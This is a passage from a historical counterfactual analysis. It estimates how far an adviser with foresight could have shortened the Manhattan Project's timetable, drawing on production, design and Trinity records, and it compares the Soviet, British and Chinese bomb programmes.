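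With plutonium it was the other way round. The project's leaders approved an implosion design in March 1945 and set the test for 4 July. The plutonium for one core had arrived by 30 May and was probably metal by mid-June, but the explosive parts were not ready. *Weapon Physics Division*, from the same official history, attributes the delay to late deliveries of moulds for the full-sized explosive parts and to a tight supply of bomb material. In mid-June the scheduling committee decided that 13 July was the earliest possible date, and on 30 June it chose 16 July to allow some important experiments.

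Even then the explosives were barely ready. The laboratory needed two full sets of castings, one for Trinity and one for a trial without plutonium, but did not have enough good ones. Carr writes that Kistiakowsky spent most of a night opening air pockets in faulty castings with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive.

| Bomb | Ready except for its core | Core material ready | Float |
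|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium gun | Early May 1945 | 24 July 1945 | Bomb: about 12 weeks |
| Plutonium implosion | About 13 July 1945 | Mid-June 1945 | Plutonium: about 4 weeks |

The official history mentions tight supply, which is hard to reconcile with the 16.2 kilograms of plutonium that Los Alamos had received by 11 July, enough for two cores. Perhaps the planners were allowing for the bomb they wanted to use soon after the test, or for the plutonium their colleagues were using for measurements.

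The third plutonium core gives a rough check on the four weeks. Enough plutonium for three cores had arrived by 1 August. On 10 August Groves (1945) told Marshall that the next bomb's final components would leave New Mexico on the 12th or 13th, so the laboratory needed about twelve days from the last delivery. The first core left for the test site about six weeks after its last delivery. We would expect a delay of about the extra month if the first core's plutonium sat unused until the rest of the bomb was ready.

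On the actual timetable, perfect knowledge of implosion would have brought the first core forward by about a month. If implosion had failed completely, the first core would have come only eight days later than it did, because the uranium bomb's last part was finished on 24 July.

The answers about implosion become much more valuable if Hanford also produces plutonium early. An adviser who sped up Hanford but said nothing about implosion could have delivered plutonium in the autumn of 1944, but it would have sat in storage until the implosion design was ready the following July.

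### What a smaller core saves

A bomb that needs less material can be ready sooner because the plants don't have to run as long. The project started with an estimate of 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, from a committee report of November 1941. At Oak Ridge's rate of output in the early summer of 1945, producing that much would have taken anywhere from six days to almost ten months. As late as July 1944, when the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun, nobody was sure how much plutonium an implosion bomb would need, according to Atomic Archive's *Hanford's Role*.

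By July 1945 the project was planning composite cores, which combined plutonium with enriched uranium. Groves's *Plan of Operations* (1945), written on 24 July, forecast about three bombs in September and, with a switch to composite cores, possibly seven in December. Wellerstein quotes the weapons historian Chuck Hansen's estimate that the composite cores tested in 1948 contained 2 to 2.5 kilograms of plutonium and a similar amount of uranium.

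The table converts these weights into days of production, using Wellerstein's figures. The assumed daily output is 340 grams of enriched uranium and 200 grams of plutonium for June and July 1945, and 1,853 grams of enriched uranium and 513 grams of plutonium for December.

| Core | Material | Days at the June–July 1945 rate | Days at the December 1945 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium gun bomb | 64 kg of enriched uranium | 188 | 35 |
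| Plutonium implosion bomb | 6.2 kg of plutonium | 31 | 12 |
| Composite core | 2.5 kg of plutonium | 13 | 5 |
| | and 2.5 kg of enriched uranium | 7 | 1 |

A composite core uses material from two plants that run at the same time, so the slower plant determines when the core is ready. At the summer production rate, a composite core is ready about 18 days sooner than an all-plutonium core, and at the December rate a week sooner. The saving for the first core is slightly under 18 days, because Los Alamos had 3.1 kilograms of plutonium on 16 May, two weeks before it had enough for the core it actually built.

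A composite core would have saved more time on the shortened Hanford schedule, where separation takes a large share of the time. If the chemists had needed 2.5 kilograms of plutonium instead of 6.2, separation would have taken 16 days instead of 41 in the fast case and 23 instead of 57 in the slower one, a saving of three and a half to five weeks. But the first bomb would then have needed material from both Hanford and Oak Ridge, so a serious failure at either site would have delayed it.

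Foresight about bomb design would have helped more with uranium than with plutonium, because the gun design used its material so inefficiently. Groves's August 1944 timetable already allowed for small uranium implosion bombs. Between early March and mid-July 1945, Oak Ridge shipped an average of 281 grams a day, so every 10 kilograms saved would have brought a uranium core forward by about five weeks.

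Suppose, purely for illustration, that implosion had halved the requirement to 32 kilograms. Los Alamos had received that much by 25 March 1945, sixteen weeks before it had 64. If Y-12 had also avoided its early faults and losses, it would have shipped 32 kilograms by about 19 November 1944. Starting construction three months sooner would have made that date only about six weeks earlier, in early October, if just the first four racetracks were brought forward, as assumed earlier. Those four would have made about 8 kilograms in the extra three months, as much as all nine racetracks would have made in six weeks that autumn.

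Early October falls within the range estimated for plutonium, early September to late October. The choice between the two materials is therefore closer than it seemed from the gun bomb's 64 kilograms, and thermal diffusion might have put uranium ahead. Plutonium would still have needed fewer plants, but an adviser who knew how to make implosion work would have had good reason to recommend using it with uranium too.

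### Whether the Trinity test could have been skipped

Carr quotes two reasons that Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who ran the Trinity test, gave for holding it. One was that the step from laboratory experiments and theory to a working bomb was enormous. The other was that if the first implosion bomb failed over enemy territory, the Americans would lose the element of surprise and might give the enemy a large amount of plutonium.

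A trusted adviser could have answered both objections, but skipping the test would have saved very little time, because the core used at Trinity was the first one ready. Workers had built the base camp by the end of December 1944, long before there was anything to test. The only clear delay to the first core was the three days from 13 to 16 July. But the test occupied about 250 technical people, some of whom might have helped elsewhere.

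The test also used up a core, and Los Alamos needed four weeks of plutonium deliveries to replace it. But the test probably delayed the first plutonium bomb used in the war by less than four weeks, because the company making the firing units was behind schedule. According to *Weapon Physics Division*, the laboratory took until the end of July to test enough of the units to be sure they were safe to use with explosives. The first live trials with one took place on 4 and 8 August.

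The people who had to rely on the bomb lacked the adviser's knowledge. Groves wanted a result for President Truman, who was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam. The aircrews needed to know how large the explosion would be, because the laboratory was still working out how strong a shock wave a B-29 bomber could survive and how far away the plane could get. They flew to Hiroshima with an untested type of bomb, but by then Trinity had shown what an atomic explosion was like.

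Even the designers had doubts after the trial without plutonium on 14 July seemed to show that the implosion would be too weak. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, concluded from the data that the bomb would probably work, and Kistiakowsky bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that it would. A single bad measurement had shaken people who had worked on implosion for a year, so an outsider's assurance would not have counted for much that day.

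The project leaders' willingness to risk a core also depended on how soon they could replace it. In 1944, when plutonium was extremely scarce, the laboratory ordered Jumbo, a 214-ton steel vessel meant to catch the plutonium if the test failed. It abandoned the plan in March 1945, when both confidence and plutonium production were rising. If an adviser had hurried out a single early core, plutonium would have been as precious as it was in 1944, and the leaders would have been equally reluctant to use their only core in a test or to drop it on an enemy untested.

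The adviser knows that the design works, but not whether last week's castings have air pockets, so a careful laboratory would still have fired at least one complete set of explosives without plutonium.

### Making the parts

Even with a finished design, people at Los Alamos and in outside factories would still have had to make explosive castings, detonators, firing units and casings. Foresight could have given them the right specifications, and perhaps better casting methods, but the moulds and firing units were late in 1945 partly because of delivery problems.

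A bomb for use in the war also needed aircraft. The laboratory fixed the outer shapes of its bombs by 1 September 1944, and the first of fifteen modified B-29s was available in October. These aircraft flew poorly, and the project replaced them with a new batch in the spring of 1945. Crews dropped 155 test bombs between October 1944 and mid-August 1945. An adviser could have supplied the dimensions a year earlier, but the crews would still have needed the practice. The first core did not need an aircraft, so none of this affects its date.

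The actual record gives a rough idea of how quickly Los Alamos could have built an implosion bomb from a known design. After the reorganisation of August 1944, the laboratory took less than two months to get work well under way in new buildings and at new firing sites. Going from an approved design in March 1945 to a usable set of castings took about four months. Adding these periods gives about six months, or October 1943 if work began when the laboratory opened in April 1943. That is probably too fast, because the casting crews of 1945 had months of practice and the laboratory of 1943 was still hiring. Allowing twice as long gives April 1944.

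Even with foresight, Hanford's first core of plutonium metal could not have been ready before about early September 1944. Work on the bomb itself could therefore have slipped by at least five months without delaying the project.

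## A shortened timetable, worked out

On the plutonium route, three stages had to happen in order: getting builders to Hanford, building a reactor, and turning its uranium into a finished core. Bomb design could proceed during all three. The table adds up the durations of the stages, starting from 1 September 1942. The resulting dates are this report's own calculation from the durations above, not a historian's estimate, and any of them could easily be wrong by a month or two.

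| Stage (months) | Actual | Answers only | Answers believed | Answers with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until builders reach Hanford | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Building the first reactor | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 12 |
| Waiting for fuel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Start-up to a finished core | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 34.5 | 31.5 | 25.5 | 19.5 |
| First core ready | 16 July 1945 | Mid-April 1945 | Mid-October 1944 | Mid-April 1944 |
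| Months saved | – | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Speed-up ratio | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

### Answers believed

If everyone believes the adviser, builders reach Hanford in mid-October 1942, which saves five months. The project saves another four months after start-up. With foresight, producing the metal for a core takes 132 to 186 days, and shaping and assembling it takes perhaps 5 to 14 more, so the last stage lasts between 4.5 and 6.5 months. The table uses the middle of that range. The core would be ready nearer to mid-September 1944 with a second separation plant, and nearer to mid-November with only one.

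The building time stays as it was, because the main shortage seems to have been of workers, and perfect drawings would not have kept them from leaving. Popp and colleagues report that the construction camp at Hanford occupied about 5,300 workers in November 1943, more than two months after builders broke ground for the reactor. By July 1944 the camp housed 45,000 people. So many workers left that DuPont hired over 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 at work.

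This may be a little too strict, because DuPont could have moved workers to the first reactor from the other two.

### Answers with priority

Priority would have eased the shortage of workers. By September 1943 the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Y-12, had 10,000 construction workers, roughly twice as many as were living in the Hanford camp two months later. With that many workers from the start, DuPont might have built enough housing in three months and the reactor in nine. Y-12 took nine months from the start of construction to its first, faulty run, but applying that figure to a reactor is a guess, and it is the least certain number in the table.

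The earliest plutonium date given so far, early September 1944, is based on the historical pace of building. At the faster pace, the reactor would be ready in mid-October 1943. But an adviser who knew about xenon would insist on loading all 2,004 channels, and there would not have been enough uranium metal for that until late November, a delay of six weeks. The operators might recover two or three of those weeks by starting with a partial load at reduced power.

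Even the late November date assumes that the pilot reactor, X-10, gets no uranium, in which case Hanford's operators would have to train somewhere else. If X-10 gets its share, the full load isn't ready until late February 1944 and the first core slips to mid-July, so the project saves 12 months instead of 15.

The more generous estimate for developing implosion is a year from the opening of Los Alamos, so the design would be ready in April 1944, just in time for the plutonium. Benford gives about the same date for a uranium bomb made with centrifuges.

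### Answers only

An adviser whom nobody had reason to trust would have to wait for the first chain reaction, on 2 December 1942. After that, officials might accept the adviser's choice of site after a quick inspection and have builders there in mid-January. The last stage would be a month shorter than it was, because the plutonium would not have to wait for the bomb. Otherwise it would hardly change, since wary operators would still raise the reactor's power step by step.

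That is rather harsh on the adviser, who by August 1944, when the reactor starts in this version, would have been right about the chain reaction, the slugs and plutonium-240. The operators might well have begun to listen. If they did, the last stage could shrink to 6.5 months and the first core could be ready in mid-February 1945, if implosion was ready too. The "answers only" case would therefore gradually become the "answers believed" case, but too late to recover the months lost at the beginning.

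### Starting in January 1942

An adviser who arrived eight months earlier would have found much less to work with. In *Those early days as we remember them (Part VII)*, Arthur Compton's assistant Hilberry recalls that the plutonium project held its first official meeting on 3 and 4 January 1942, less than two weeks after he joined, and had about 40 members in March. By early May the Chicago laboratory had a staff of 153, including about 20 high-school boys, according to the Department of Energy's *Making of the Met Lab*.

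| Stage (months from 1 January 1942) | Answers only | Answers believed | Answers with priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until builders reach Hanford | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Building the first reactor | 18.5 | 18.5 | 12 |
| Start-up to a finished core | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 20.5 |
| First core ready | 1 January 1945 | 1 May 1944 | Mid-September 1943 |
| Months saved, out of 42.5 | 6.5 | 14.5 | 22 |
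| Speed-up ratio | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

In the first column, the adviser gets purified oxide for the Chicago pile three and a half months sooner, so the chain reaction comes in mid-August 1942 and the builders start six weeks later. In the other two columns, the builders have to wait for the law under which the Army took possession of the land. When everyone believes the adviser, an arrival eight months earlier brings the first core forward by five and a half months.

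These dates require enough uranium and graphite. The Chicago physicists guessed early on that a reactor making a kilogram of plutonium a day would need at least 100 tons of uranium. But *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942), dated 9 March, lists contracts for only 36 tons of metal, less than a tenth of the 400 tonnes that one full Hanford load required, allowing for scrap. An adviser could have corrected the order at once. With the right method of making metal as well, the load might have been ready by about the end of April 1943, more than six months before the reactor in the second column could start.

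Graphite supply is tighter. One Hanford reactor needed about 1,500 tonnes. By November 1943 suppliers had delivered over 350 tonnes for the Chicago pile and over 600 for X-10, besides anything they had already made for Hanford. To start a reactor in mid-November 1943, the builders would have needed all the graphite by about that summer, some 18 months after the adviser's arrival. Suppliers would have had to deliver about 83 tonnes a month, compared with the roughly 55 a month that X-10 alone took during 1943. They could probably have done so if they had an order.

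The schedule in the third column is much harder to meet, because the reactor would start in May 1943 and need all its graphite by about the beginning of that year. Los Alamos would also have had to open several months before it did. The building times would therefore allow a date of mid-September 1943, but the graphite probably could not have been supplied in time.

It is also unclear whether anyone would have granted such a priority. Roosevelt wrote on 11 March 1942 that time was "very much of the essence" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*), but the project did not get its high rating until September. The date of his first approval is uncertain too. Reed points out that the handwritten month on the note, usually dated 19 January, could also be June, which would make it a reply to a later and larger plan. If so, an adviser who could offer only answers might have spent the spring of 1942 waiting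 for a decision.

### Which stage matters most

The next table starts from the 25.5 months of answers believed, counted from September 1942, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | First core (months) | Difference (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 0 |
| Builders arrive in March 1943, as they did | 30.5 | +5 |
| Building takes 12 months, and X-10 keeps its uranium | 23.5 | −2 |
| Building takes 12 months, and X-10 gives up its uranium | 20.5 | −5 |
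| Building takes 3 months longer than it did | 28.5 | +3 |
| Two separation plants and no avoidable waits | 24.5 | −1 |
| Xenon comes as a surprise | 28 | +2.5 |
| No answer about sealing the slugs | 28.5 | +3 |
| No answer about implosion | 34.5 | +9 |

The timetable depends most on the assumed pace of building. Building takes 18.5 of the 25.5 months, and the 12 months allowed with priority are partly a guess. Once building is down to 13.5 months, the reactor is ready as soon as the fuel is, even without X-10, so building any faster would not shorten the timetable.

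In the last row, a missing answer about implosion delays the first bomb by nine months and cancels the whole saving. In practice, the uranium bomb would have shortened that delay. With foresight, Oak Ridge could have shipped enough uranium for a gun-type bomb at some point between early November 1944 and late January 1945, and Los Alamos needed about a week to finish the last part. The first bomb would then have come one to three and a half months after mid-October. Each of the other missing answers adds about three months, so an adviser who left out just one could still have lost a good part of the gain.

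As with the brewery, the differences should not be added together. If the slugs are three months late, the builders can also be three months late without delaying the project further.

### One bomb or a steady supply

All these dates are for one core. In the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* of 15 December 1942, Bush's Military Policy Committee set a target of one bomb a month. It quoted a review committee's assumption that this would take about 15 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 a month.

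By Wellerstein's figures, Hanford first made more than 15 kilograms of plutonium in a month in October 1945. The committee had thought there was a good chance of reaching the target by the end of June, so the plant was over three months late. It still made enough plutonium for bombs roughly on time, because a core took only 6.2 kilograms, less than planned, and Hanford made 6.9 kilograms in May, 5.2 in June and 6.6 in July.

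With foresight, one reactor would have been enough for a bomb a month, since at full power it could make enough plutonium for a core in 27 days. Three reactors could do so in nine days. Only the first core would have required a long wait, because the next batch of slugs would already be in the reactor while the chemists processed the previous one.

The quickest route to a single bomb would have slowed production of later ones. If DuPont had skipped the second and third reactors to finish the first sooner, the tenth core would have come about eight months after the first. With all three reactors at full power and enough separation plants to keep up, it would have come in under three months. A government that wanted to demonstrate one bomb might have accepted that delay in 1942, but one that expected to need several, as the American military did, probably would not have.

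### The forecasts of the time

People inside the project also estimated when a bomb would be ready. Several gave dates close to those in the tables, even without perfect foresight.

| Date of forecast | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | Compton's review committee | Not before 1945 |
| January 1942 | Compton | A bomb by January 1945 |
| March 1942 | Bush | Possible in 1944 |
| May 1942 | The heads of the research programmes | Six bombs by July 1944, possibly by January 1944 |
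| Autumn 1942 | DuPont | Plutonium in quantity by 1945 at best |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | A good chance of a bomb a month by the end of June 1945 |

Compton's timetable of January 1942 called for a chain reaction by January 1943, the first plutonium from a reactor by January 1944 and a bomb by January 1945. The chain reaction came a month early, and the X-10 pilot reactor was running two months before the second deadline. The bomb came six and a half months late. Nearly all the delay was therefore in the last step, from a pilot reactor to a production plant. The timetable was a good forecast given how little information Compton had. Smyth describes the estimates that the scientific leaders exchanged at a meeting in January 1942 as "no more than guesses".

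Compton's date matches the one for an adviser who arrived that month with only answers, though this is partly luck. Compton seems to have assumed that nothing would go badly wrong, which is much of what an adviser could have ensured, but he still allowed a year to find out whether a reactor would work.

The March forecast is harder to check because Bush gave no date for a bomb in his covering letter. He wrote that the schedule was unchanged and that, by the next summer, the project could select the most promising methods and start production plants. The 1944 date that Gosling reports presumably comes from the summary Bush attached.

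The May forecast was the most optimistic. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* traces it to a meeting on 23 May between the programme heads and James Conant, the chemist who was Bush's deputy. They hoped for six bombs by July 1944 and perhaps by 1 January, although they had not settled on a method. Even an adviser who arrived that September with priority for labour and materials would have had one core in April 1944 and perhaps three or four by July.

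By December the forecast had moved to 1945. Scientists now expected the bomb to need 15 to 25 kilograms of material, up from 5 to 10 in June. The leaders had hoped to narrow four methods down to one or two, but still had three. The plan that Bush sent to Roosevelt in June cost $85 million, according to Reed, and the one in December about $400 million. The committee gave the larger bomb and the extra methods as reasons for the higher cost. They must also explain some of the delay, since larger plants take longer to build.

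The committee's December report also gave an extremely small chance of reaching a rate of one bomb a month before 1 June 1944, and a somewhat better chance of doing so before 1 January 1945. With the adviser's answers believed, the first core comes in mid-October 1944, between those two dates. With priority, it comes before the first date. This makes sense if the committee's early dates depended on nearly every open question turning out well, since an adviser would have brought about the same result by answering the questions.

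Much of the remaining difference comes from the size of the core. If the first plutonium core had needed 15 kilograms instead of 6.2, the quickest schedule worked out earlier would have taken 189 days with one separation plant, instead of 117. Irradiation would have taken 120 of those days and separation 69. The delay of nearly two and a half months would have moved the first core to the very end of 1944, about when the committee, in its summary, expected bomb production to begin.

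The committee was more pessimistic about priorities than about physics. It wrote that without the highest priorities nobody could predict a date, and the accumulated delays might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime effort. The Manhattan District also says that the pace of its work depended greatly on priorities. Both were arguing for resources or explaining how they had used them, but the sensitivity table supports the same conclusion.

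The two most cautious forecasts were also among the best. Compton's committee gave the first in May 1941, when it was still considering slow-neutron bombs, which would not have worked. DuPont gave the second in the autumn of 1942. It knew how long chemical plants take to build, but no one had yet run a reactor, and it said it thought the chances were low.

### The German best case

Popp and colleagues estimate that a German plutonium bomb would have taken four years in the best case, from mid-1940 to mid-1944. That is nearly twice as long as the best case of 25.5 months for an American project whose leaders believed the adviser.

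The four years are mainly a deadline. They run from June 1940, when German physicists could read in an American journal about the route to the element later called plutonium, to the Allied invasion of France in June 1944. Popp and colleagues conclude that building a few bombs in that time was very unlikely but not totally impossible.

The German project would also have started further back. In mid-1940 Germany had no working cyclotron, the machine American scientists used to make their first traces of plutonium, and nobody there had a sound theory of how a bomb would work. The American count begins in September 1942, after American scientists had done that groundwork.

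Germany would have had serious difficulty getting the materials for a reactor. Its graphite was too impure, so the reactor would have used heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons while absorbing very few. The Norwegian plant that supplied Germany made 10 kilograms a month at first and eventually 180 with an improved process. Even at the higher rate, the plant would have needed 35 months to make the roughly 6,300 kilograms held by the first American heavy-water reactor, which ran at only 300 kilowatts. Popp and colleagues think that Germany could have built more heavy-water plants, though bombers could have reached them. German factories made only 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, about a twentieth of one load for a Hanford reactor.

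Labour sets a limit too. Popp and colleagues take the V-2 rocket programme's 60,000 forced labourers and concentration-camp prisoners, a third of whom died, as the largest workforce Germany could have spared. These workers would have had to build the reactor and the separation plant underground.

But the main difference is that the German best case assumes no foresight. Popp and colleagues doubt that German scientists could have worked better or faster than the Allies, so they base their timetable on the Manhattan Project, which took about three years from its formal start to the first few bombs. They then have the Germans start about a year earlier. Those three years include the months the Americans spent choosing a site, dealing with xenon and finding out that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb.

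## Later programmes that began with many of the answers

The Soviet Union, Britain and China all began their main atomic bomb programmes after Hiroshima had shown that the bomb worked, and each already knew a good deal about how to make one. The Soviet programme is the closest to a test of foresight, because Soviet scientists knew the most detail and their government was in the greatest hurry.

### What Soviet scientists already knew

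Soviet spies had been reporting on the British and American projects since 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed on detailed descriptions of the plutonium implosion bomb. The Americans then gave away more by publishing Smyth's account, and a Soviet edition of 30,000 copies appeared in 1946. Chernyshev (2025), a Russian weapons scientist who writes with open national pride, calls the intelligence paramount until 1945 but thinks the Soviet Union's own efforts mattered more afterwards.

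The information changed Soviet decisions. In 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, learned that Fermi's pile had worked and decided to concentrate on plutonium. The project's leaders later gave priority to copying the American bomb. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates that learning about details such as xenon poisoning and the implosion method saved the project about two years.

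But the scientists still checked the answers. Kurchatov compared the intelligence with Soviet measurements, and his laboratory built F-1, a small graphite reactor much like the Chicago pile. The bomb designers used more than 100 tonnes of explosives in their own experiments. The Soviet project therefore falls between answers only and answers believed. Some of the checking would have been necessary anyway. F-1, for instance, also tested the purity of the graphite and uranium for Reactor A, the first production reactor.

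### The Soviet timetable

The dates for Reactor A's operation and the first plutonium metal come from Diakov (2011), *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*. The construction start date comes from *Industrial uranium-graphite reactors for plutonium production*, and most of the other dates come from Chernyshev.

| Date | Event | Months from 20 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1945 | The government sets up a committee to run the project | 0 |
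| 1 December 1945 | A decree establishes the plutonium works in the Urals | 3 |
| August 1946 | Building work begins on Reactor A | 12 |
| 25 December 1946 | First chain reaction, in F-1 | 16 |
| 10 June 1948 | First chain reaction in Reactor A | 34 |
| 22 June 1948 | Reactor A reaches full power | 34 |
| 22 December 1948 | The separation plant starts work | 40 |
| 16 April 1949 | First plutonium metal | 44 |
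| 29 August 1949 | First test | 48 |

The Soviet project took 14 months longer than the American one, counting the American project from Groves's appointment. Lack of urgency can't explain the difference, since the Nuclear Museum describes a crash programme on Stalin's orders after Hiroshima, and the original plan of 1945 called for a test in 1947.

### Uranium

The Soviet Union's biggest problem was that it had hardly any uranium. According to Chernyshev, its mines yielded 2 tonnes in 1944 and 7 in 1945. In 1947 workers in Central Asia processed 176,000 tonnes of ore to get enough concentrate for about 25 tonnes of metal. That is roughly 7,000 tonnes of ore for each tonne of uranium, compared with less than two for the Congo ore on Staten Island.

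Reactor A needed 120 to 150 tonnes of uranium, which Soviet mines would have taken five or six years to supply at the 1947 rate. The project avoided this delay by seizing German stocks, which contained enough uranium for 150 to 200 tonnes of metal. F-1 used about 46 tonnes, so if both reactors had used only German material, 104 to 154 tonnes would have remained for Reactor A, with very little to spare for scrap.

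Chernyshev argues that an earlier decision to build a Soviet bomb would hardly have brought it forward, because the country lacked uranium. This argument would suit a defender of the wartime leadership, but the mining figures support it. Kurchatov reportedly said that the discovery of 100 tonnes in Germany had brought the reactor forward by several years. In 1942 the Americans had trouble refining uranium but already had plenty of ore, so the delay caused by the Soviet shortage has no bearing on how fast they could have gone.

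### Building and running Reactor A

Reactor A took almost 22 months to build, compared with 13 months for B Reactor from groundbreaking to start-up, even though Reactor A's rated power was only 100 megawatts. Chernyshev writes that 45,000 people built the plutonium works with very little machinery, in the same time as the Americans. This overstates the builders' speed, since the Americans took 21 months from approving their full-scale plants to starting a reactor, and the equivalent Soviet period was 30 months.

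Once Reactor A was running, the operators raised it to full power in 12 days, compared with 131 for B Reactor. The Soviet operators had an easier task because their reactor produced only about 0.8 megawatts per tonne of uranium, compared with one at Hanford, so less xenon built up. Still, 12 days is very close to the 11 F Reactor took, which is the figure used in the shortened American timetable.

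Reactor A also had faults that espionage had not prevented. Diakov describes corroding aluminium tubes, swollen and broken slugs, and water leaking into the graphite. After each leak, the operators had to stop the reactor for up to ten hours to dry it out. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that they shut the reactor down and replaced all the tubes, and it did not run again until 26 March. Soviet engineers knew that the slugs and tubes had to be watertight, but they still had to learn how to make them watertight.

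The long repair probably did not delay the first bomb much. Diakov puts Reactor A's output in 1948 at 16.5 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than two American-sized cores. The repair would have mattered more if many of the damaged slugs were unfit for the separation plant, or if the operators had to reload them because they had no others.

### Separation and metalworking

The first slugs spent about 100 days in Reactor A and then cooled for 30 to 40, so they should have been ready for separation by late October or early November 1948. The separation plant did not start until 22 December. The chemists and metallurgists then needed nearly four months to produce the first metal, and more than four months after that to finish the core.

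The Soviet programme took just over eight months to get from opening its separation plant to the test. The Americans had needed less than seven, although they were still working out how to achieve implosion. The Soviet scientists had no reactor like X-10 to make plutonium for practice. Their F-1 reactor had no proper cooling system and could average a megawatt for only about half an hour at a time, so they had much smaller samples to learn from.

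The fastest version of the American timetable saves three months by giving X-10's uranium to Hanford. The Soviet experience suggests that delays in the separation plant and the metal workshop could have cancelled some or all of that saving.

Enriched uranium took longer still. The Soviet government decided on the same day in December 1945 to build a gaseous diffusion plant and the plutonium works. The diffusion plant first produced uranium enriched to 75 per cent in November 1949, after the plutonium bomb had been tested, and the first Soviet bomb to use enriched uranium followed in 1951. Soviet engineers kept working on centrifuges too, but did not bring them into operation until 1958. They were in less of a hurry by then because their diffusion plants worked, but the delay still makes it harder to believe that American factories could have gone from a good centrifuge design to a bomb in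 20 months.

### Britain and China

British ministers decided to build a bomb on 8 January 1947. William Penney, who led its design, had worked at Los Alamos, but the Americans had kept British scientists largely away from Hanford. Britain therefore knew more about the bomb than about the plants that made its plutonium. British engineers built two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, and cooled them with air instead of water. The programme was civilian, and its staff received ordinary civil service pay.

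China's leaders decided in January 1955 to build a bomb. The Soviet Union helped at first, notably with a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, but withdrew its experts in 1960, during a famine in China. The Chinese used enriched uranium in their first bomb because they had no plutonium yet.

The table divides each programme into the same stages. "Plant" means the first production reactor, or in China's case the Lanzhou enrichment plant.

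| Stage (months) | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the start of building the plant | 11.5 | 12 | 8 | About 36 |
| Building the plant | 13 | 21.5 | 37 | About 72 |
| First operation to test | 9.5 | 14.5 | 24 | About 9 |
| Total | 34 | 48 | 69 | About 117 |
| Date of test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 3 October 1952 | 16 October 1964 |

The eight months in the first row make Britain look faster than it was, because its atomic energy organisation had been at work since early 1946. The 24 months in the third row are mostly due to the separation plant, which started only in early 1952, more than a year after the first reactor. A country in a hurry would have built the two at the same time, as the Americans did.

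China's bomb was an implosion bomb with about 15 kilograms of uranium, less than a quarter of what the Hiroshima bomb contained. Los Alamos had received 15 kilograms from Oak Ridge by early January 1945. If the electromagnetic plant had avoided its early faults and losses, it could have shipped that amount by about July 1944, three months before the plutonium date in the answers-believed timetable.

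That July date is doubtful because it assumes that new operators would have done as well as experienced ones, and because Oak Ridge's product was less highly enriched than China's. The Chinese designers also worked almost twenty years later, with better knowledge and equipment. But an adviser who knew in 1942 how to make such a bomb might well have preferred uranium, and that choice could then have shortened the project by more than nine months.

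### Repeat reactors

The Americans and the Soviets soon built more reactors with people who had built them before. These reactors are a better test of how much time knowledge saves than Britain's and China's first plants.

| Reactor | Counted from | First operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| B Reactor, Hanford | Groundbreaking, August 1943 | September 1944 | 13 |
| AV-1, Soviet Union | Decision to build, September 1948 | April 1950 | 18 |
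| DR Reactor, Hanford | Public announcement, August 1947 | October 1950 | 38 |
| R Reactor, Savannah River | Start of construction, June 1951 | December 1953 | 30 |

The quickest repeat was in the Soviet Union. On 25 September 1948, while Reactor A was still developing leaks, the government decided to build three 300-megawatt reactors. According to Diakov, the first, AV-1, started on 5 April 1950, about 18 months after the decision. That period presumably includes much of the detailed design, but the builders already had a site, a workforce and a separation plant. The second reactor started a year later, and the third nearly a year and a half after that.

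The postwar American reactors took longer. Engineers at Hanford feared that D Reactor would fail, so they built DR Reactor next door to replace it. The Hanford Site reports that by the time DR came into use in October 1950, they had more or less solved D's problems and could run both. DR took 38 months, which includes planning and so overstates the building time, but the government had already chosen the reactor type and owned the land. The next reactor began operating in 1952, according to the Hanford Site's *C Reactor*.

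The Atomic Energy Commission went back to DuPont for its next plutonium works, at Savannah River in South Carolina. The company's president was now Crawford Greenewalt, who had watched B Reactor lose power in 1944. The commission asked for DuPont's help on 12 June 1950, and construction of R Reactor began almost exactly a year later. Construction took 25 months and testing another five. The other four reactors each took between 31 and 37 months from the start of construction to operation.

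Savannah River was not a true repeat, because its reactors used heavy water instead of graphite and also had to make tritium, a form of hydrogen for the new hydrogen bombs. Nobody knew how much tritium the bombs would need, so DuPont put off some design decisions. The Korean War had also left the project short of workers, and there were too few heat exchangers.

Even allowing for all this, it is striking that the first production reactor was also the quickest to build. Later builders knew far more but had far less pressure and far fewer workers, which suggests that the pace of building depended more on effort than on knowledge.

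### How the shortened timetable compares

The 48 months that the Soviet Union took do not show that foresight is of little use. To measure what the answers were worth, we would have to compare the Soviet programme with the same programme without them, not with the American one. Rhodes's estimate provides a crude version of this. If the intelligence saved two years, the project would otherwise have taken 72 months, and the speed-up ratio is

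72 ÷ 48 = 1.5.

The ratio was 1.4 for an American project that believed its adviser from September 1942. The agreement is encouraging, but Rhodes's figure of two years is a judgement, and Soviet scientists also benefited from Smyth's account and from knowing that a bomb would work.

The long total times for Britain and China are even weaker evidence of how fast the United States could have gone. Both countries had much smaller industrial resources for the job, and neither was fighting a world war. The times for separate stages are more informative, especially where several programmes took about the same time.

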